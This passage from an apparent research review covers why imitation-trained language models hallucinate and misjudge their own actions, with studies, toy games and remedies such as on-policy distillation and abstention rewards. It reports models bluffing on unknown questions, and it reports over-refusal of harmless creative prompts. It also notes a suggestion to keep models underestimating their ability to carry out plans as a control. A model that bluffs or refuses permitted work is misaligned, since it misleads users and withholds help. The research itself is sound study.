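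Gekhman and colleagues also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". Trained on the original answers and stopped at the best point, the model answered 43% of test questions correctly and 57% wrongly. Trained on the new ones, it answered 36% correctly and 22% wrongly, and declined to answer 41%. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang et al., 2024) similarly found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions mimic the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in its training. A clone should behave this way, because it learns how people respond to the questions it can't answer. If those people knew the answers, it learns to produce something that looks like an answer.

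The damage to existing knowledge is harder to attribute to cloning. A model that has learned to guess when it doesn't know the answer should still answer correctly when it does. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) therefore compared cloning with two other explanations: the model might run out of room for facts, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones.

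In one experiment, researchers taught a small Qwen model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from those of real cities, such as Bergadena (Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random labels such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned every new fact in both cases. Learning a million facts about places with city-like names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points, while facts about randomly labeled places lowered it by at most 4 points, however many there were. With 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points for random labels, 3.8 and 7.2 points for names scrambled to two different degrees, and 10.3 points for city-like names.

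Interference can explain these differences, but cloning can't, because the model practiced answering unknown questions equally often in each condition. But Kaplan and colleagues measured only whether the model forgot facts it had known, not whether it made up answers about places it knew nothing about, which is the subject of Schulman's account.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a pattern that fits cloning somewhat better. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study, and taught a small Qwen model some of these facts before fine-tuning it. When all the fine-tuning questions about one attribute, such as field of study, were about people the model didn't know, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half, even for people it did know. A small number of unknown facts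 did much more harm when the fine-tuning data included no known facts of the same type.

The network also attended less to the person's name when it produced the answer. This is reasonable if it has learned nothing about the people in question, because until it memorizes the new facts, the name is useless and a typical field of study is the best available guess. The name is still useful if the training set also includes people the network has already learned about. Adding a small amount of already learned data near the end of training largely restored the attention and reduced the errors. However, the errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, regardless of meaning, so the model seems to have learned something shallower than a general policy of bluffing.

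### Changing only what the model knows

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 2,079 prompts and responses from a collection written by volunteers and broke the responses into single claims. They checked whether the base model, Qwen3-4B, already knew a claim by asking it several differently worded questions. They then made three training sets in which the model already knew all, half or none of the factual claims that depended on its knowledge. Each set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

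The trained models then wrote biographies of 500 people. The last column is calculated from the number and share of claims that an automatic checker confirmed.

| Known claims in training | Refusals | Claims judged true | Claims judged false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | About 2,500 |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | About 6,500 |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | About 5,700 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 times and another 4 times. Presumably the model that refused 214 times could learn to refuse when it recalled too little, because its training answers never went beyond what it knew. For the other two, recalling nothing did not predict a refusal in training. This is good evidence for Gao and Schulman's view, since the experiment changed little except whether the writer of the answer knew more than the model. But the answers in the 100% set contained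 more claims on average (16.5, compared with 12.6 in the 0% set), and the experiment used only one base model.

Models trained on fully known claims also made fewer mistakes when they did write a biography, averaging about 9 false claims, compared with 13 for models trained on half-known claims. Some of this difference must come from which people the models wrote about, because a model that refuses to write about obscure people avoids the biographies in which it would make the most mistakes.

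Training a model on its own answers keeps out facts that only human writers knew, but it still trains the model to guess, because a base model's answers include guesses. Becker and colleagues tried a method of this kind, and it didn't reduce false claims.

A model trained on answers limited to its own knowledge also sometimes made the opposite error, refusing when it didn't need to. It refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of these asked for creative writing, which didn't require factual knowledge.

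### Rare facts and rewards for guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a base model makes things up because some facts are too rare to learn, and that later training fails to stop it because most tests reward guessing. This explanation doesn't depend on any difference between what writers and models know while writing.

The first part is a theorem about facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose a model trains on N questions with answers, and let s be the share of these examples that contain the only answer to their question. With probability at least 99%, the model's error rate satisfies

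error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays) and δ measures miscalibration. If 20% of the examples are facts that appear once, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18%. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred exactly once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training data, many others don't appear at all, and the model has to guess those.

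A model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would be badly calibrated. If the writers answered 95% of the questions, δ would be 0.95 and the bound would not imply any errors. Training with the log loss pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-trained base model answers about as often as the writers did, even on questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

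This is Gao's argument in another form, although Gao calls cloning miscalibrated and Kalai and colleagues call base models calibrated. Both are right, because the model's probabilities are calibrated but its text is overconfident. Dates it gives a 1% probability are correct about 1% of the time. But people who give a birthday usually know it and seldom add that they are guessing, so text that imitates them gives the reader a definite date without the 1% probability.

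Kalai and colleagues also conclude that developers teach models to bluff after pretraining by optimizing for test scores that reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right scores better on average than no answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

Becker and colleagues' results show that the effect doesn't require such rewards. Their training contained no scores, and changing only the known claims changed how often the model refused. Later training doesn't always increase bluffing either. When Becker and colleagues tested three published stages of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, it refused 9 of the 500 biographies after training on demonstrations, 200 after training on preferences, and 229 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.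 This supports Schulman's view that learning from feedback helps, although the developers of other models may reward guessing more.

Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming fabrication on next-token prediction, which can lead a model into openings it can't finish correctly, such as "Adam Kalai was born on". They say that people also produce one word at a time, and that any model fitted to the distribution of text would make errors. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover self-delusion, which begins after the guess. Their theory also leaves out cases in which the prompt and response alone don't show whether an answer is right. In their example, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model answers about cellphones. Self-delusion does the most harm in these cases of "hidden context", which they list as a possible extension of the theory.

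### Telling self-delusion from ignorance

A wrong answer shows only that the model didn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, which is a sign of ignorance. To show self-delusion, one would have to find that the model became surer of a date because it had just written it.

Consistency isn't enough either, because a model that has called the author Adams should keep doing so for the rest of the review, as any writer would. Hallucination snowballing is ambiguous for the same reason.

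We can tell the two apart when something outside the model reveals the truth. Suppose that after the model has guessed an author, the customer photographs the title page, and a program adds the printed name to the text. The log loss on that name measures how wrong the model's prediction was. A model that treats its guess as a guess assigns each of the two authors a probability of 50%, so its loss is 0.69 nats. A model that treats its guess as a reviewer's statement assigns the guessed author a probability equal to the fraction of the time that reviewers were right.

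| How often reviewers name the right author | Model's confidence in its own guess | Average loss on the title page | Loss due to ignorance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 80% | 80% | 0.92 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 99% | 99% | 2.31 nats | 0.69 nats |

The model has equally little information about the customer's book in every row. Only the reliability of the people it learned from changes, so any loss above 0.69 nats is due to self-delusion. An experimenter could train small models on three sets of invented reviews and check whether the results match the third column. With an existing base model, an experimenter could compare the loss on the title page when the model has guessed a name with the loss when a reviewer who had the book has given the same name. Self-delusion predicts that the model will be equally confident in both cases, but that its confidence will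 be justified only when the name came from the reviewer.

The fine-tuning experiments show that training a model to imitate better-informed writers makes it guess more often. They can't measure whether the model then treats its guesses as true, because it never sees how its answers were graded. This matters most for agents, which act on what they have written and get feedback from their environment.

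## Can an imitator misjudge what it will do next?

An imitator asked to succeed may avoid a plan it would have carried out perfectly, because most of the people it learned from would have failed at it. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*. As in self-delusion, the model treats its own action as evidence about whoever would normally have taken it, but here it wrongly predicts what it will do next.

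The failure appears when a model learns from players of mixed skill and then has to win. A common way to get it to play for a win is *conditioning on success*, where every training record begins with a token for the result and the user later prompts the model with the token for a win. The model then chooses each action as often as players who went on to win did.

### The three-card game

In an example by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A game that opens with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does later. All other games lose. The best opening is therefore a diamond, as long as the player follows it with two more.

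Suppose the players in the training data choose at random. Of those who open with a diamond, a quarter go on to choose two more, so the share of winners who opened with a diamond is

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3.

A model that has learned these records exactly opens with a diamond a third of the time. It then always adds two more diamonds, because every winner who opened with a diamond did. It always wins after this opening, but it chooses its opening as if a diamond gave it only a ¼ chance of winning. Overall, it wins two thirds of its games, while the random players win three eighths and a perfect player wins all of them.

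Only part of this loss comes from misjudging the later moves. If the model foresaw its own play, the ¼ in the formula would become 1, and it would open with a diamond two thirds of the time. It would still open with a heart the rest of the time, because a model conditioned on success chooses moves in proportion to how often they lead to a win. A model with accurate foresight could avoid this by always taking the most probable move, but a model without it would then open with a heart every time and win only half its games.

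The problem is worse for longer plans. If the game had ten rounds and the only sure way to win were to play ten diamonds in a row, the model would open with a diamond in one game out of 257.

The model plays better when its data include better players. If one player in ten were an expert who always chose diamonds, the model would open with a diamond 49% of the time. If the records also named the experts and the model had to play as one of them, it would always choose diamonds. So specifying a skilled player can work better than specifying a win. Douglas and colleagues suggest that predictor-policy incoherence may help explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well.

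### Retraining on its own wins

Suppose the model now plays many games and is retrained on the ones it won. It opens with a diamond in a third of the games and wins all of them, and it opens with a heart in the other two thirds and wins half of those. Each opening accounts for half the wins, so the retrained model chooses each half the time. Every further round of play and retraining doubles the odds of a diamond, because a diamond opening wins twice as often as a heart opening.

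| Player | Opens with a diamond | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 38% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 67% |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 75% |
| After two | 2/3 | 83% |
| After three | 4/5 | 90% |
| After four | 8/9 | 94% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that such retraining leads to an optimal policy if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every situation. The proof covers any game with a fixed number of steps, finitely many situations and actions, and a win or a loss at the end.

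The proof works backward from the last move. At that move, each round of retraining multiplies the probability of an action by its chance of winning, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If actions a and b win with probabilities w_a and w_b, then after k rounds the odds of a against b are the original odds times (w_a / w_b)ᵏ. The probability of choosing the best action therefore approaches 1, and the same reasoning then applies to the move before. Equally good actions keep their original proportions, so the model retains the habits of the players it was trained on wherever those habits don't affect the result.

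Convergence can be slow. If one action wins 60% of the time and another 50%, it takes 26 rounds to go from choosing them equally often to choosing the better one 99% of the time. The condition on the starting policy also matters in practice. A model that always takes its most probable move never opens with a diamond in the three-card game, so it can't learn to do so from its own games.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) already had a similar result for a method that weights each recorded action by the reward that followed it. When the only outcomes are wins and losses, this amounts to training on the wins. The paper proved that the method finds the best policy if the learner can set its action probabilities in each situation independently. A neural network can't do this, because changing its parameters to improve its choices in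 one situation also affects its choices in others.

### Hidden past and unknown future

Both failures survive unlimited data of the original kind, but they differ in other ways.

| | Self-delusion | Predictor-policy incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| What the model misjudges | A hidden fact about its situation | Its own later actions |
| Can it occur when nothing about the game is hidden? | No | Yes |
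| Example | A box picked at random seems sure to hold the prize | A diamond opening seems likely to lose |
| Usual effect | Too much confidence | Too much caution |

The caution in the last row applies only if the model will play better than the players in its data. If it plays worse, the same mistake makes it too bold, so it starts plans that those players could finish but it can't.

Douglas and colleagues also show, with a simpler proof, that retraining removes self-delusion. In records of a model's own random picks and their real results, half the picked boxes contain a frog, so a model trained on these records correctly predicts a prize half the time. One exact retraining is enough, without an expert's help, provided that the prize is placed independently of the model's choice and the results come from real boxes. Retraining corrects the model's predictions but doesn't help it find the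 prize.

Training only on won games helps against predictor-policy incoherence, but it would leave self-delusion intact. If every game in which the model found a frog were deleted, the remaining records would look exactly like the expert's. Correcting the delusion requires training data that includes the losses.

### A padlock and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining as a remedy for self-delusion, using a simulated padlock that opens when 15 switches match a secret code. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts in the training data knew the whole code, so they never needed more than 15 flips. A small transformer trained on their games could learn the ten fixed settings but not the other five. It did learn that the lock opened once an expert had finished with those five switches.

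The researchers then had the model play and trained it on its own games, marking a game as a failure if the model didn't find the code. They measured its delusion as the KL divergence between the probability it gave to the lock opening and the true probability.

| Training | Delusion | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Games with random moves only | Not reported | 0.05% |

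For comparison, a model that was certain of success when its real chance was 1 in 4 would score 1.386. Retraining removed most of the false confidence but hardly raised the success rate, as expected, since the code was still secret. The model in the last row learned only from random moves and almost never opened the lock, which shows the value of imitating experts first.

The second test used a *Decision Transformer*, a transformer that predicts the course of a game from a desired result. It learned from all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and then played to win against an opponent who moved at random. A win scored 1 and a draw ½. The model trained further on 10,000 of these games, then repeated the cycle of playing and training.

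| | Score moving first | Score moving second | Incoherence moving first | Incoherence moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model's scores improved even when it moved second, although it had moved first in all the retraining games. Incoherence fell and then rose again. Douglas and colleagues point out that their theory guarantees a decline only in the limit. They measure incoherence as the KL divergence between the model's moves when it plays to win and its moves when it doesn't, so it reflects how much asking for a win still changes the play. This divergence can grow while a model improves. In the ten-round card game, it rises about fortyfold over the first seven retrainings before it starts to fall.

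Training on a stronger player's games should improve play even if it doesn't remove incoherence, so the experiment is better evidence that retraining improves play than that it removes incoherence.

### Does this happen in language models?

Language models seldom start from a token that indicates success, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Suppose a base model is continuing a page headed "A correct proof". Half of all writers try a short, tricky proof and succeed 10% of the time, while the other half try a long, routine one and succeed 60% of the time. One in seven correct proofs is then tricky, so the model starts a tricky proof one time in seven, even if it could complete nearly every tricky proof it started.

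The example works only if the model is better than the writers at finishing a tricky proof. In the card game, conditioning on success guarantees this, because the winning move is obvious from the records. But a heading can't make a model recognize every wrong step in a proof. If the model would fail as often as the writers do, its caution is justified. If nobody asks for success, a base model that has learned human text well predicts typical human continuations and then writes them, so it doesn't misjudge what it will do next.

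Most assistants have also trained on their own outputs with feedback, which the theory predicts will reduce the problem. Douglas and colleagues suggested testing full-scale language models for predictor-policy incoherence as a next step, but published tests are hard to find. One could give a base model problems that can be started in two ways, force it to try each, and record how often it succeeds. The model would show predictor-policy incoherence if, when free to choose, it followed the writers' success rates rather than its own.

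Douglas and colleagues also suggest that developers might deliberately preserve the failure so that a powerful model underestimates its ability to complete complex plans.

### Do models expect to do worse than they do?

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports that every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 programming tasks it would solve. This is indirect evidence against the idea that models picture a less able agent doing the work, because that should lead them to underestimate their chances.

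In another experiment, models decided whether to accept each of nine contracts in a row. A contract paid a dollar if the model solved a task and cost a dollar if it failed, and the tasks were chosen so that a model could solve about half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted too many contracts. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures to accept only about half, while GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit. On longer software tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

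Agents also remain overconfident after finishing the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini agent estimated its success rate at 77% after completing its attempts, but the actual rate was 22%.

Language models tend to overestimate how long their work will take. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that GPT-5 typically overestimated the time it needed by a factor of 6 and GPT-4o by a factor of 3.6, often predicting minutes for work that took seconds. Two small open models tended to underestimate. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer agents on 222 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts were too long in 83% of cases, GPT-6 Astra's in 66% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 63%.

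One possible explanation for both errors is that a model forecasts its work by imagining a competent person, who is slower but more likely to succeed. The evidence on time counts against at least the simplest version of this explanation. In an earlier experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol estimated about three times as long. These models evidently distinguish their own speed from a person's. They may still misjudge their own speed because, as Garikaparthi notes, it depends on hardware and network delays that a model can't observe.

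### Whose behavior do they predict?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran the closest test of whether a model mistakes itself for a typical agent. They asked models from six companies to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test, such as how often they would give up a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated the predictions with what the models did.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
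|---|---|
| About itself, from a description of the test | 0.04 |
| About itself, after seeing the exact questions | 0.24 |
| About capable AI agents in general, after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |

A model's predictions about itself also fit other models almost as well. So when a model describes itself, it mostly describes a typical AI assistant, with a bias toward good behavior. This resembles the mistake in the card game, except that the typical agent is an AI rather than a human writer. This evidence is about what models answer when asked, and a model that describes itself badly could still choose its plans well.

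Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models on records of their own behavior. The models became better at predicting the behavior they had trained on, but the training also changed that behavior, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

Other experiments have found some self-knowledge. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict features of their answers to hypothetical questions, such as the second letter. GPT-4o was right 33% of the time before training on such questions and 49% afterward. Llama 70B, after training, predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's answers with 32% accuracy. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that an advantage like Llama's can come from differences between the models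 rather than introspection.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a similar advantage without special training. They also asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. Differences between models can't explain this, but the request for a prediction may simply have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly. Naphade and colleagues found signs of this in another model's internal workings.

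In Binder and colleagues' tests, even models trained to predict their own responses did no better than guessing the most common answer when asked about a long response, such as how long it would be or what a story's main character would be named. A model choosing between plans would have to predict long outputs like these.

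## Which remedies work, and on which failure?

The most reliable remedy for compounding error is feedback on situations the learner's own actions lead to. To correct self-delusion, the feedback must also come from a person, program or environment that has the information the learner lacks. Several widely used methods meet only the first condition, so they can make a model better at continuing its own text without making it less sure of its guesses.

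### Scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, was an early attempt to show a language model its own output during training. For each token in the context, the method randomly chooses whether to keep the writer's token or use one sampled from the model. Either way, the model must predict the writer's next token. Training starts with only the writers' tokens and gradually shifts to the model's own. The method contributed to the winning entry in an image captioning competition that year.

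Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling teaches the wrong distribution. Suppose half of all texts read "good morning" and the other half "happy birthday". If the model's sample replaces "good" with "happy", the training target is still "morning", so the model learns to continue "happy" with "morning". If a fair coin decides whether each context word comes from the text or the model, the model with the lowest loss continues "happy" this way 25% of the time. If all the context words come from the model, this rises to 50%, because the first word then gives no information about the target. More data can't correct this, since even a perfect model of the texts would have a higher loss than the model that makes these errors.

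Scheduled sampling sometimes replaces a word in the training text with the model's own prediction, but keeps the original next word as the label. If the writer wrote "good morning" and the model replaces "good" with "happy", scheduled sampling still trains it to predict "morning", even though the writer might have continued differently after "happy". DAgger avoids this mistake by asking the expert what to do in each new situation the learner reaches. Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling did well in the image captioning competition because its users stopped training before it converged.

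Huszár proposed another explanation for strange output. Minimizing the log loss minimizes KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the distribution of human text and Q is the model's. This divergence is large if the model gives too little probability to something people write, so a model that can't match people exactly spreads its probability widely and sometimes produces text that nobody would write. The reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), is large if the model writes things people wouldn't. Huszár preferred to minimize this one but considered it impractical because it requires knowing how likely people would be to write any given text.

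### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues designed *counterfactual teaching* for cases where the expert knows something the learner can't see. Suppose the game with the prize and the frog lasts several rounds and the prize stays in the same box. Training then works as follows.

1. The expert learns where the prize is, but the model doesn't.
2. The model gives each box a probability and picks one by sampling.
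3. The expert names the box he would open, and the model is adjusted to give that box a higher probability, whichever one it picked.
4. The model's own pick is opened, and the model also trains on predicting what is inside.
5. The next round continues from the model's pick and its result.

In the games where the model picked box 1, the expert would name box 1 half the time and box 2 the other half, before anyone looks inside. The model therefore learns that its own pick is no evidence of which box the expert would name. If a frog appears, the expert always names the other box. The model could not have learned this from his recordings.

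According to Swamy and colleagues, this procedure is equivalent, under the log loss, to an algorithm that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 to prevent compounding error. The same kind of training can therefore deal with both failures, provided the expert sees the hidden variable.

A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert. If a recording reads "opened box 2, found the prize" but the model picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found there. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 is worse, because he opened it only when it held the prize. Ortega and colleagues point out that more data wouldn't solve this, even if the recordings contained every possible sequence of events.

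The learner needs either assumptions about the hidden variable or new experience in addition to the recordings. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings can suffice under strong assumptions, but in practice they also use data from exploration. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers the expert's goal from the recordings and then lets the learner practice. Swamy and colleagues proved that such methods can match the expert's average performance in the long run without asking him anything, provided that the feedback eventually reveals the hidden variable and the learner can recover from its early mistakes.

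*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a learner with access to rewards can still learn to act optimally from an expert's confounded recordings. But Swamy and colleagues note that this learner sees the hidden variable after training, which makes its task much easier.

Shao and colleagues observe that many applications can't realistically provide an expert who answers questions. Pretraining is one of them, for the same reason that DAgger is hard to apply there.

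### On-policy distillation

*Distillation* trains one language model, the student, to match another, the teacher. In the usual version, the student learns from answers that the teacher wrote, which is behavior cloning. This is one use of *supervised fine-tuning*, the general term for training a pretrained model on example answers. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* describes the procedure:

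1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher calculates how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens after the same preceding text.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. The student is adjusted to make tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely.

A token scores −2.3 if the student gave it a probability of 50% and the teacher gave it 5%, and +1.1 if the student gave it 30% and the teacher gave it 90%. The average score is the negative of the reverse divergence that Huszár wanted to use. That divergence is practical here because we can calculate the probability of any text under the teacher, which we can't do for the human population.

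Thinking Machines, an AI company, compares ordinary distillation to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. It compares on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each move the beginner makes. The company cites the following results from the developers of Qwen3, for training that starts from the same distilled model.

| Training | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | GPU hours |
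|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with a model that scored 60% on the mathematics problems after supervised fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The company estimates by extrapolation that fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score.

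*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller gains from applying the standard method to three students after supervised fine-tuning. Average scores on four mathematics competitions rose from 20.1% to 20.9% for the smallest student, from 47.0% to 50.8% for the next, and from 52.9% to 58.1% for the largest. These gains are measured from each student's starting point, so they don't show what more fine-tuning would have achieved. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell for the two smaller students, but this may be an artifact, because the "before" figures are exact fractions of the number of problems, while the "after" figures are estimates from resampling, which tend to be lower.

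The method also has an equivalent for cases where only the teacher's text is available. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style*, had a teacher read the failed attempts of a small web-browsing agent, find the first mistake and rewrite every step from there on. The teacher rewrote the agent's reasoning and notes as well as its clicks, because correcting only a click leaves the reasoning behind it unchanged. Agents trained on these corrections succeeded about 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points more often than agents trained by other methods, including behavior cloning and reinforcement learning.

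### When the teacher can't help

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher knows how to continue the student's text. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested this by cutting off long student answers at various points and letting the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. All of these answers ran past 16,000 tokens, so many had probably gone badly wrong. Still, the result suggests that the teacher has a problem similar to the student's, because it is continuing text it would not have written.

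Training on long answers can therefore fail. Li and colleagues got the best results when they limited answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and training became unstable at limits of 10,000 and 15,000. In the 15,000-token runs, the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread toward the beginning. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists unreliable guidance on student-written text among the method's three main failures.

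A small mismatch can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues used a student and a teacher that mark the end of an answer with different special tokens. The teacher scored the student's end token badly, so the student stopped producing it. The student almost never produced the teacher's end token, so it didn't learn to use that one. Its answers grew longer and began to repeat themselves. The teacher's scores didn't correct this, because the teacher also tends to repeat itself after repetitive text. Giving both models the same end token prevented the collapse.

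The update rule makes it hard for the student to learn a new token. When the student samples a token with probability p, the update changes that probability by an amount roughly proportional to p(1 − p)². For the same score, the change is on the order of a hundred times larger at p = 0.3 than at p = 0.001, and the student samples the rarer token only once in a thousand tries. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers first, so behavior cloning remains a useful first stage even for a method meant to correct its faults. They also improved average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points by switching to the ordinary direction of the divergence wherever the student gave the teacher's preferred tokens too little probability.

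A stronger teacher isn't always better either. Li and colleagues took a small model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used on-policy distillation to train it on feedback from a larger model with slightly higher scores. The student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, because on-policy distillation is still imitation and the teacher's behavior replaced the better behavior the student had already learned.

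For models that handle both images and text, *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) reports that on-policy distillation with a small budget could compete with fine-tuning on filtered answers only where the teacher reliably finished its solutions. Otherwise, the students often failed to finish the same problems as the teacher. Teachers that make occasional random errors may still be useful. Sriraman and colleagues proved that feedback on the student's own text can avoid the exponential penalty of learning from a noisy expert's recordings.

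### Does the teacher know what the student doesn't?

Thinking Machines describes a student model that calculates how many ice cubes are in a hot frying pan and overlooks that they melt. The teacher gave low scores where the student began to go wrong, but not at the final answer, because that answer, though wrong, was easy to predict from the preceding text.

This is sensible for finding the cause of a mistake, but it is also why we shouldn't expect ordinary on-policy distillation to cure self-delusion. Suppose a student guesses that the novel in a customer's bag is by Adams, and the teacher can't see the bag either. The teacher learned from reviewers who knew which book they were reviewing, so once the student has named Adams, the teacher expects a discussion of Adams's earlier work. It then gives the student good scores for continuing confidently from the guess.

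The result should differ if the teacher has more information. Li and colleagues mention a variant called self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher after receiving extra information, such as the correct solution. This closely resembles counterfactual teaching, because the teacher sees the hidden variable and evaluates text that the student wrote without it.

The direction of the divergence could also affect how often a student asks questions. In the town with two stations, a clone asks "Which station?" in 5% of sales, as the clerks do. Suppose the clerks issue the right ticket in 94.9% of sales and the wrong one in 0.1%. A student that minimizes the reverse divergence gives each action a probability proportional to the geometric mean of the clerks' probabilities for the two kinds of customer. These means are 0.05 for asking and √(0.949 × 0.001) ≈ 0.031 for each ticket, so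 the student asks in about 45% of sales. It asks more often than the clerks because either ticket would be a serious mistake for half the customers. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that an informed teacher could make a student more cautious than the teacher.

### Rewarding results

Reinforcement learning on outcomes needs a way to score results but doesn't need an expert. The model makes an attempt, and training makes the attempt's tokens more likely if it succeeded and less likely if it failed. Since the model wrote the whole attempt, including its mistakes, it can learn to recover from them. This may partly explain why reasoning models ignored earlier errors in the running-total task.

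Rewards also discourage acting on a false belief. In the five-armed bandit, a clone whose own choices have led it to treat a wrong arm as the best wins on 30% of its pulls, while one that has found the right arm wins on 55%. Training on reward would favor the behavior that led the model to the right arm. The model would then outperform the expert, since always pulling the best arm wins 75% of the time.

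Training on a score has two important limits. First, the score has to depend on the hidden variable. If a grader reads only the finished review, a polished review of the wrong novel scores as well as one of the right novel. Second, a false belief has to affect what the model does. If the game with the prize and the frog ends after one pick, a model that is certain of the prize wins exactly as often as one that expects it half the time, so both get the same reward. Douglas and colleagues proved that training on the contents of the boxes the model opened would correct its prediction.

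The scoring rule also affects whether a model guesses. *TIAR* (2026) notes that rewards with only two levels encourage guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticized. Suppose instead that a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. A guess with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than saying "I don't know" only if p is above 0.5. If a wrong answer scores −9, p has to be above 0.9.

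Experiments suggest that such rewards work. *TIAR* cites a 2025 result by Wei and colleagues in which three-level rewards reduced hallucinations by 19.1%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for saying "I don't know" could significantly reduce wrong answers with little loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

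Developers could instead fine-tune a model on examples of people declining to answer. *KARL* (2026) argues that this mainly teaches fixed patterns of refusal, so models refuse harmless questions too. Developers also have to make separate examples for each model, because models differ in which questions they can answer. *REIN* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and has the model attempt each question several times. If no attempt is correct, training rewards "I don't know", and if at least one is correct, it penalizes declining to answer. This directly addresses Gao's complaint about behavior cloning, because whether the model should decline depends on what it can answer, not on what a human writer knows.

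### Retrieval and fuller context

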